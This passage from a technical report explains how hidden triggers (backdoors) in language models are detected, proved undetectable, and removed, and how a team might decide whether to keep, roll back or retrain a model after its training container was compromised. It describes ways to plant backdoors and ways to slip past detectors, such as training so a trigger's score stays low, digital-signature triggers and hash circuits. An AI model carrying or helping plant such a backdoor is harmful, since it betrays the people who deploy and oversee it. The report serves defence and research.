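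### Probing internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested one on the same models. They recorded the activations $h$ for pairs of contrasting statements, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point that way:

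$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot \big(\bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}\big).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC of over 99%, without requiring the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour. An AUROC of 99% means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

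The probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains one. It can't search for triggers, so a team that runs it on ordinary test prompts will see nothing unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to probes in general. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in service, where the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. But if it flagged even 1% of ordinary prompts, a service with a million prompts a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily.

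The high score may also be specific to those models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the signal may not appear in another model family, or with a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Detectors based on activations exceeded an AUROC of 94% on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. On a trigger that depended on biographical details about the user, two of these detectors did hardly better than guessing, although the backdoor worked. A method that doesn't rely on activation patterns was nearly perfect on both triggers.

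Some probes work only if the investigator already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into simpler features, on models with a backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. The selected features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but selecting them involved comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. The features that best detected the trigger did not always control the change of language. An investigator can use this method to study a backdoor after finding it, for example to check whether two strings activate the same one.

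### Analysing the weights themselves

Some tests never run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the difference between a fine-tuned model and a trusted reference. The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a particular token must have changed how its early layers react to that token. The method works as follows:

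1. It runs the trusted base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary and records the token's internal representation $x[k]$ at each early layer.
2. It subtracts the reference weights from the suspect ones. For each token it calculates $\sigma(k)$, the average length of $\Delta W\,x[k]$ over the matrices that read the token, where $\Delta W$ is the change in a matrix.
3. It repeats this with pairs of clean fine-tuned models to find the normal mean $\mu(k)$ and spread $s(k)$ for each token.
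4. It ranks the tokens by $z(k) = (\sigma(k) - \mu(k))/s(k)$, taking each token's highest value across the layers it reads.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning changes a model's response to some tokens more than to others. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens in a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:".

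Khilar set the rules before testing them on new triggers in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar also acted as an attacker trying to avoid detection.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
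| Also filled those layers with noise or with changes from a clean model | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

With the last attack, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. An attacker who knows the formula can add the score to the training loss. Filling the layers with noise did not weaken the backdoor either.

The false-alarm figures come from only six clean models. A version of the method that adjusts for different training settings flagged none of them, while the unadjusted version flagged two. The models are also very small. Khilar cites earlier work in which a method for spotting poisoned add-on weights was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but had an AUROC of only 65% at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, also concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on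 large, complex models.

Using the method after a long exposure would take a lot of compute, because it needs at least five clean fine-tuned models and a separate reference model. They don't have to learn the same task, but if each had to train for as long as the exposed part of the invented run, the six would take 48,000 steps, more than twice the whole original run. Nobody has shown that the method works on changes as large as those from thousands of pretraining steps. For some specially constructed backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no efficient analysis of the weights can detect them.

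### Planted backdoors and an unknown attacker

All these detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted or obtained with a known trigger, so they could count the misses. Nobody can do this for an unknown attacker's backdoors. The rates apply to the team's model only to the extent that its attacker would have built a backdoor the same way.

Hughes and colleagues doubt that a serious attacker would plant a backdoor like the ones used in tests. Most test backdoors come from cheap fine-tuning runs with many poisoned examples, a short fixed trigger and one conspicuous behaviour. These runs often change the model in other ways too, so it might fail an ordinary audit before anyone searched for a trigger. Someone who controls a training container for 8,000 steps could spread poisoned examples thinly through pretraining and choose a subtler behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions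 research on triggers that no search of short strings would find, such as several fragments spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

They also expect many false alarms if the tester doesn't know what the attacker wanted. Ordinary models have countless responses that work very much like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". The team can narrow the search by asking what an attacker could gain from its model. With a coding assistant, an attacker might plausibly aim for security holes or unwanted downloads, and the team can measure both.

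A clean result is worth more if the attacker's likely methods resemble the tested ones, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the team believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner raises no alarm. If the scanner catches 36 of 41 such backdoors and never flags a clean model, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 5/41}{0.10 \times 5/41 + 0.90} \approx 1.3\%.$$

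If only half of the backdoors this attacker might have planted are of the tested kind, and the scanner misses all the others, the chance falls only to 5.9%. If none are, it stays at 10%. The team can't work out which figure applies from the scanner's published rate, because that depends on who the attacker was and what the malicious code could do. A copy of the code may therefore be more informative than another scan.

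## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Current scanners and probes miss some backdoors, and better ones may catch more. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no test of a finished model can catch them all if some widely held assumptions of cryptography are true. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model approves it. A team whose training container was compromised is in a similar position to the bank, because someone else may have interfered with its model's training.

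### What "undetectable" means

In this theory, a test is any program that receives a model and answers yes or no. Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with the attacker's version of it. Both make random choices, so each can produce many different models. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ says yes almost equally often for both:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \operatorname{negl}(n).$$

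Here $h$ is a model from the honest procedure, $\tilde h$ is a model from the attacker's, and $n$ is a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. The function $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

If a scanner flags 5% of honest models, it must also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its result gives almost no information about whether a model is backdoored.

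The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, it also gets the complete model, including every weight. Both versions define undetectability relative to a particular honest procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable in one kind of network may be obvious in another.

### Hiding the trigger behind a digital signature

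Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor in which the attacker adds a check to an existing classifier. The check divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and determines whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If the results match a secret pattern of $n$ bits, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives its usual one. With $n = 100$, an input chosen without knowledge of the pattern has less than one chance in $10^{30}$ of matching it. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But the pattern is part of the network, so anyone who reads the network can find it and make inputs that trigger the backdoor too.

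A digital signature removes this weakness. As with signed container images, only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The attacker builds the backdoor like this:

1. The attacker generates a private key and the matching public key.
2. The attacker treats every input as three parts: a message $w$, a single bit $y$, and a field $\sigma$ long enough to hold a signature. In a loan application, the last digits of various amounts could serve as the field.
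3. The attacker adds a part to the classifier $h$ that uses the public key to check whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $w$ and $y$.
4. If the signature is valid, the new model $\tilde h$ gives the answer that $y$ specifies. If not, it gives the same answer as $h$:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

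To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any input, sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $w$ and $y$ with the private key, and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n + 1$ bits of the input.

Suppose a tester finds an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. They can disagree only if the input contains a valid signature, and the tester doesn't have the private key, so the tester has forged a signature. Any efficient method of finding triggers would therefore also be an efficient method of forging signatures, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist.

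The argument holds even if the tester has all the weights, because the network contains only the public key. It also holds if the tester has seen many inputs with working triggers, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones. Trigger searches like those in ToxScreen would therefore fail against this backdoor, however much the tester improved them.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. On ordinary inputs the signature check fails, and in most natural designs the gradients for its weights are then zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any yes-or-no classifier immune to gradient descent. They run three copies of the network and take the majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so the final answer stays the same and every gradient is zero. A team would probably notice this version, because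 fine-tuning would have no effect on the model.

However, a tester who has the weights can look for the backdoor itself rather than a trigger. The part of the network that checks signatures may be recognisable, and the general construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that one signature scheme fits into four layers, so adding it wouldn't make a deep network deeper, but they could not prove that those layers would look like trained ones. The signature backdoor has therefore been proved undetectable only in the black-box sense.

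### Hiding the backdoor from someone who sees the weights

Their white-box theorem covers a tester who has every weight, but it applies to much simpler networks. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit $i$ has a vector $g_i$ and an offset $b_i$, both of which the program draws at random and never trains. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The classifier's answer is the sign of

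$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of the matching entries in $g_i$ and the input $x$.

The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. Suppose one unit has $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If $\langle g_i, k\rangle = 2.5$, adding $k$ changes the 0.1 to 2.6 and the cosine to −0.81. This happens in every unit, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer, unless the sum was already close to zero.

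The backdoor works whatever output weights training produces. The attacker can leave the data and the training code alone and tamper only with the random numbers that determine the hidden layer.

An honest program draws the $g_i$ from a normal distribution, which forms a round cloud of points. The attacker's cloud looks the same from almost every direction, but along $k$ it consists of thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A tester who doesn't know $k$ would have to find that one direction in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions. This problem is closely related to continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that solving continuous learning with errors is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed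 to resist quantum computers relies on that task being infeasible.

The proof that no efficient test can detect the backdoor works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some efficient test can tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones.
2. Take a collection of vectors that came either from the normal distribution or from the layered one, without knowing which.
3. Use these vectors as a hidden layer and train the output weights in the usual way.
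4. Give the network to the test. Its answer reveals where the vectors came from, so the test has solved a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

The test would fail even if it received the training data and the random numbers. A replay from the saved hidden layer would also match the recorded weights exactly, because training did follow the declared program. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. If the run recorded a seed, the clean-generator check described earlier would expose the altered numbers.

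Unlike with the signature version, others can copy this backdoor. Its trigger is always the same vector, so anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the trigger, then add it to any input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both undetectable in the weights and impossible for others to copy.

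"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The attacker makes the hidden layer's random weight vectors vary slightly more along a secret direction. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph. This backdoor can only turn a negative answer into a positive one.

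### How far the proofs reach

These theorems show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors. Many other backdoors are detectable, including most of those used to test Microsoft's scanner. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through poisoned data to usually leave traces that a test could find.

The white-box proof depends on a random hidden layer that never changes. Training a transformer changes all its layers over many thousands of steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that a backdoor in the initial weights would survive that training. This question doesn't arise for the invented run because its initial weights came from the original image.

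Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out another obstacle. The proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution that a pretrained model's weights come from. They also note that the 2022 work included no experiments on a real architecture. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether someone could build the Fourier version with ordinary numerical libraries, and which parts are harder than the theory suggests. It offers no new theorem.

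Two other recent papers try to extend the results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to bring cryptographic undetectability to modern networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a construction that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power. If backdoored and honest models are that similar, nearly every honest model must also have inputs that work like the attacker's triggers, and the attacker's advantage is knowing how to find them.

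All these theorems concern tests of the finished model. They don't make the software that planted the backdoor, such as an altered random number generator, any harder to find.

### Cryptographic backdoors in language models

Draguns and colleagues applied a similar idea to transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They built a cryptographic hash function, the kind that produces a container image's digest, into a transformer's weights. The model hashes part of its prompt and starts the hidden behaviour only if the result matches a stored value. A tester who finds that value still can't work out which text produces it. "Unelicitable" means nobody without the trigger can feasibly make the model show the behaviour, even with access to all the weights.

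The backdoor is not fully undetectable, because someone who examines the weights may recognise the added circuit. The attacker also has to write the circuit into the weights directly, since ordinary training doesn't produce it. A compromised save function could in principle do this.

Choudhary and colleagues cite a stronger result by Kalavasis and colleagues, who planted white-box undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The result assumes that the developer obfuscates the model before release to protect trade secrets or private data, so it doesn't cover ordinary weights files, which aren't obfuscated. Choudhary and colleagues also consider this type of obfuscation still impractical.

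### What poisoned data alone can't do

An attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker with a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. The model learns the rule only from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. Kaneko proves that if such a backdoor works, a defender can feasibly learn its rule.

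The proof uses the attacker's own training program. If the program turned a certain number of examples into a model that follows the rule, it is an efficient way to learn that rule, and a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run it to do the same. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker's training would have failed as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two types of rule that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When finding the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

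This theorem would normally cover a malicious data loader that only adds poisoned examples, or an altered loss function that trains on such examples but makes no other use of the secret rule. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the random numbers, or designs the examples around a secret key. A compromised container can let an attacker do all three.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't help a team find out whether its model has a backdoor. The proof assumes the defender already has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, but a team that has never seen the trigger has no examples of it.

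### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can also watch for the trigger while the model is in service, as with probes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from the distribution to be the trigger.
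3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The second step is essential, because defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger. Real attackers usually choose it, so the positive results below don't directly apply to them.

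With unlimited computing power, a defender can detect whether an input triggers a backdoor. The defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 contains none of the affected inputs about 80% of the time, and the new function then usually behaves like the function before the backdoor was added. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

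The best possible chance of winning is about $1 - c\,\varepsilon d$, where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, $d$ is usually at least as large as the number of weights. With a billion weights, the guarantee would be useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The method also takes exponential time.

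Christiano and colleagues prove two results about defenders with realistic computing power. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if a class contains all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The original circuit in the second proof is obfuscated too, so that result doesn't cover an attacker who starts from an ordinary trained model.

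Decision trees show that defence can be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves at that depth or deeper together receive at most about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many tests to separate the trigger from nearly all other inputs. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, without learning anything.

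Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that inspect how a model reaches its answer, but they haven't proved that any exist for neural networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested doing this with a form of randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. It works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

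Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid asking the model about inputs near the suspicious one. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. Suppose the user wants 17 + 25, and the program works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

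1. 17 + 60 = 77
2. 25 − 60 = 65 (modulo 100)
3. 77 + 65 = 42 (modulo 100)

If the program handles all three correctly, the user has the right answer without asking for 17 + 25. With a 15% error rate, this happens about 61% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right after enough attempts.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this kind of method works for machine-learning models if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, if the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers on several random ones. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so a backdoor that affects few inputs is unlikely to change those answers. A similar method works for polynomials. Both methods clean up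 one answer at a time, while a third produces an entire clean model for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

All these methods only send inputs to the model and look at its answers, so they also work against backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can detect. They rely on assumptions about the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control, and the model can be malicious in any way as long as it is accurate on average. A defence is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. They consider their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Nobody has found a structure in language that would let a defender calculate the right answer to one prompt from a model's answers to random other prompts.

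## Deciding whether to keep, roll back or retrain

No test of a finished model can rule out every backdoor, so the team has to choose among five options without proof that its weights are clean.

| Option | Findings that favour it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | The malicious code only stole keys, and nobody used them to change files or run other code | The team may have missed part of the payload |
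| Keep them with restricted permissions | The evidence is incomplete, and the model can do its job with little access | The model can still give harmful answers |
| Try to remove a backdoor | The team knows the trigger, or can't afford to retrain | The backdoor may survive, or there may be a second one |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and continue on an independent stack | The code could have changed the weights, and a safe checkpoint exists | The team may be wrong about the checkpoint |
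| Retrain from the start | No checkpoint is safe, or the exposure began at step 1 | The attacker may also have altered the stored data |

The payload is usually the best guide to whether a team should keep its weights. The malicious Lightning release did not change the training code, so a team that trained with it has good reason to keep its weights if it revoked the stolen keys before anyone used them. A team that ran the malicious Trivy program on a training machine has less reason to keep them, because that program could download more code.

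An attack on the weights is also more plausible if the attacker targeted this team in particular, for example by breaking into its build service and altering only its training image. Someone who puts malware on PyPI reaches thousands of organisations and probably wants keys that are easy to sell. An attacker who knows little about the model could still tamper with it, because the blind attack on the loss function needs only a rough idea of the task.

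The model's use determines how much damage a backdoor could do. If a model only sorts a company's own documents, an outsider has few chances to show it a trigger. A coding agent reads web pages and can run commands, so an attacker could easily show it a trigger and gain a lot by doing so. Published weights are a special case because the team can't recall them.

A team can limit the damage from a possible backdoor by restricting the model's permissions, without changing the weights. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests listing everything an AI system can connect to, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access. The guide covers AI systems in general, but the question is useful here because anyone who knows the backdoor's trigger may be able to use the same permissions. For a coding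 agent, the team could block network access and require a person to approve each command. This would stop most unwanted downloads, but not a subtle security hole in code that a reviewer accepts.

### What each option costs in the invented example

The amount of compute needed to retrain depends on the last safe checkpoint. The table gives each amount as a share of the original 20,000-step run, assuming that every step uses the same compute.

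| Action | Steps | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one segment | 1,000 | 5% |
| Retrain from step 12,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Retrain from the separate copy of step 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Retrain from the start | 20,000 | 100% |

Replaying all the exposed steps with Open-1B's method would take far more GPU time. The method is 5.2 times as slow as ordinary PyTorch, so replaying 8,000 steps would take $0.4 \times 5.2 \approx 2.1$ times as much GPU time as an ordinary run of all 20,000. It would also work only if the original run had used the same reproducible operations. In that case the original run would have been equally slow, and the replay would take 40% of the GPU time it used. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B for 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, so repeating 40% of that run on the same machines would still take about 11 days.

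Replaying every exposed step in order just to check the old weights has little point, because running clean software from a safe checkpoint to step 20,000 produces a retrained model, whether or not it matches the old one. Retraining has to go through the steps in order, but each segment's replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so if time is short, eight clusters could check all eight segments at once. If everything matches, the team can clear the old weights in an eighth of the time retraining would take.

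### When a sampled replay is worth having

Replaying one or two segments makes sense in a few situations, provided the team can restore the full training state and knows how much difference to expect from rounding.

- **The team is leaning towards keeping the weights.** A clear mismatch that it can't explain would change its mind for 5% of the cost of the run.
- **Many runs used the image.** The team can replay a segment of each and retrain the ones that differ first.
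- **Other people already have the weights.** Retraining gives them a replacement, but doesn't tell them whether the model they have been using was altered.

The segment from step 12,001 to 13,000 is a good first choice because any retraining would begin with the same steps, so a team that later decides to retrain will have already done an eighth of the work. The last segment is the other obvious choice because it produces the file people use.

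A sampled replay isn't worth the effort if the team will retrain anyway and nobody else has the weights.

### How much a passed test should change the judgement

Suppose the team believes there is a probability $p$ that its weights contain a backdoor. It runs a test that finds a share $d$ of backdoors and never flags a clean model. If the model passes, the probability becomes

$$q = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

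With $p = 5\%$ and $d = 60\%$, this is $0.02/0.97$, or about 2%. Both inputs are invented, as are those in the table. The table shows the probability that remains after a pass.

| Probability before the test | Test finds 30% | Test finds 60% | Test finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

The starting probability of a backdoor matters at least as much as the quality of the test. A team that began at 50% and passed a test that finds 90% of backdoors should still be more worried than a team that began at 5% and ran no test. There are no publicly known cases from which to estimate the starting probability, so the team should try several values and see whether its decision changes.

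The detection rate is just as uncertain when the attacker is unknown. A second test helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. If two tests each find 60% of backdoors and their misses are independent, passing both lowers a 5% chance of a backdoor to 0.8%. If both tests miss the same backdoors, the chance stays at 2.1%, the same as after passing one test.

False alarms hardly affect the meaning of a pass, but they make an alarm much weaker evidence. If the test also flags 10% of clean models, a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being compromised, while an alarm raises that chance to only 24%.

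The same formula works when the team replays only a sample of the segments. If an attack would alter half of the eight segments, replaying two at random has a 79% chance of detecting it, so two matches lower the probability of an attack from 5% to 1.1%. If an attack would alter only one segment, two matches lower the probability to 3.8%.

To turn the probability $q$ into a decision, the team can compare the cost of retraining, $C$, with the damage a working backdoor would do, $H$. If retraining removes the risk, it is worthwhile when $qH > C$. Suppose the original run cost $50,000, so retraining from step 12,000 costs $20,000. With $q = 2.1\%$, retraining is worthwhile if a backdoor would do more than about $970,000 of damage. With $q = 9.1\%$, the threshold is $220,000. A backdoor in a coding agent used by many companies could easily do more damage than either figure, but one in an internal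 document sorter probably wouldn't. Restricting the model's permissions lowers $H$, which can make it better to keep the weights.

This is only a rough guide, because the damage is hard to estimate and may fall on people outside the team. Still, it suggests that a team with a cheap training run should usually retrain without spending weeks on tests.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

Removing a backdoor takes far less computing than retraining the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five removal methods on two language models with 4 billion weights each. They gave each model six backdoors, one at a time. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse the task or insert a secret key into code. The table shows how often, on average, the backdoors still worked afterwards.

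| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | 28% |
| CROW | No | 5% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% |

BD-VAX makes backdoored copies of the model to find which parts a backdoor tends to change, suppresses those parts, and fine-tunes the model. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its activations change less abruptly from layer to layer. It did well on Gemma but lowered the model's general ability by 15% and raised the share of harmful answers by 20 percentage points.

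NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, edits the weights directly. It compares the model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ that the backdoor uses, then changes the matrices that write to the activations so that they no longer write along $b$. The difficulty is that $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The method therefore makes the change along $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to those refusal directions:

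$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

In one test, removing $b$ without this precaution raised the share of harmful answers by 14 points, while the full method raised it by 6. NEEDLE stopped the code backdoors completely, but one refusal backdoor in Qwen3 still worked on 15.5% of the prompts that contained its trigger. Refusal backdoors are harder for NEEDLE to remove because they make the model refuse, and NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals.

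Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also work well once the team knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested self-distillation, where the model learns from itself, on language models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. After 600 training steps on 512 clean prompts, average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. The experimenters used a trigger that their own detector had found.

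A team that doesn't know the trigger can't rely on a little more clean training to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) pretrained backdoored models for 20 more steps on clean text, about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. They then trained the models to ignore one known trigger, which also suppressed some of the other backdoors. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German disabled one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence kept working almost every time when the researchers removed other kinds.

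This suggests that a team could try to remove the attacker's backdoor by planting one of its own and then removing that. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent with 8 billion weights. The original backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time. Planting a second one erased about 56% of them across 115 experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger set off the planted behaviour, so a team that tries this should plant something harmless. Unlearning the planted backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activations even when it behaved normally.

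Pruning, which deletes weights or larger parts of a network, gives less consistent results. In *Patronus* (2025), it lowered attack success from 76% to 15% on a film-review task but only from 88% to 55% on recognising offensive tweets. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which parts to delete without knowing the trigger, and found that the best choice depended on the type of trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one pruning method stopped base models, which have had no safety training, from working at all. The model from the invented run would be a base model if it came straight from pretraining. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker can also prepare a model so that pruning brings out the bad behaviour.

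Merging the suspect weights with a clean model, by averaging or otherwise combining the two sets of weights, is a poor repair because the merged model can inherit a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor designed to stay dormant until somebody merges the model. Fine-tuning the merged model lowered attack success to 25% or less, but pruning and the CROW defense left it above 80% with one common merging method.

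A team that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure whether an attempt to remove the backdoor worked. The team would know only that the model passes its tests, which it may have done before the attempt. Removal makes most sense if the team has found a trigger and needs a temporary fix while it retrains.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) describes recovery options similar to those above. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates software or changes credentials. In harder cases it returns to an older version, and in the hardest it may have to retrain the model completely. NIST advises organisations to test backups of models and datasets for poisoning before restoring them, and to define in advance what would trigger a rollback. It warns that earlier models may have the same fault, as every checkpoint from step 13,000 onwards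 does in the invented run.

The recovery entries don't specify how much evidence should lead to a rollback or to retraining. The document is also only a preliminary draft. In mid-November 2026, NIST's page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still listed it as under review after public comments.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on guidelines that the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, and CISA, its US counterpart, published in 2023. The code calls for organisations to be able to restore a "known good state", to have a tested recovery plan, and to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. Before the attack, these provisions would have given the team a reason to keep a protected copy of its checkpoints, but they don't cover whether to retrain.

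### Models and data derived from the suspect weights

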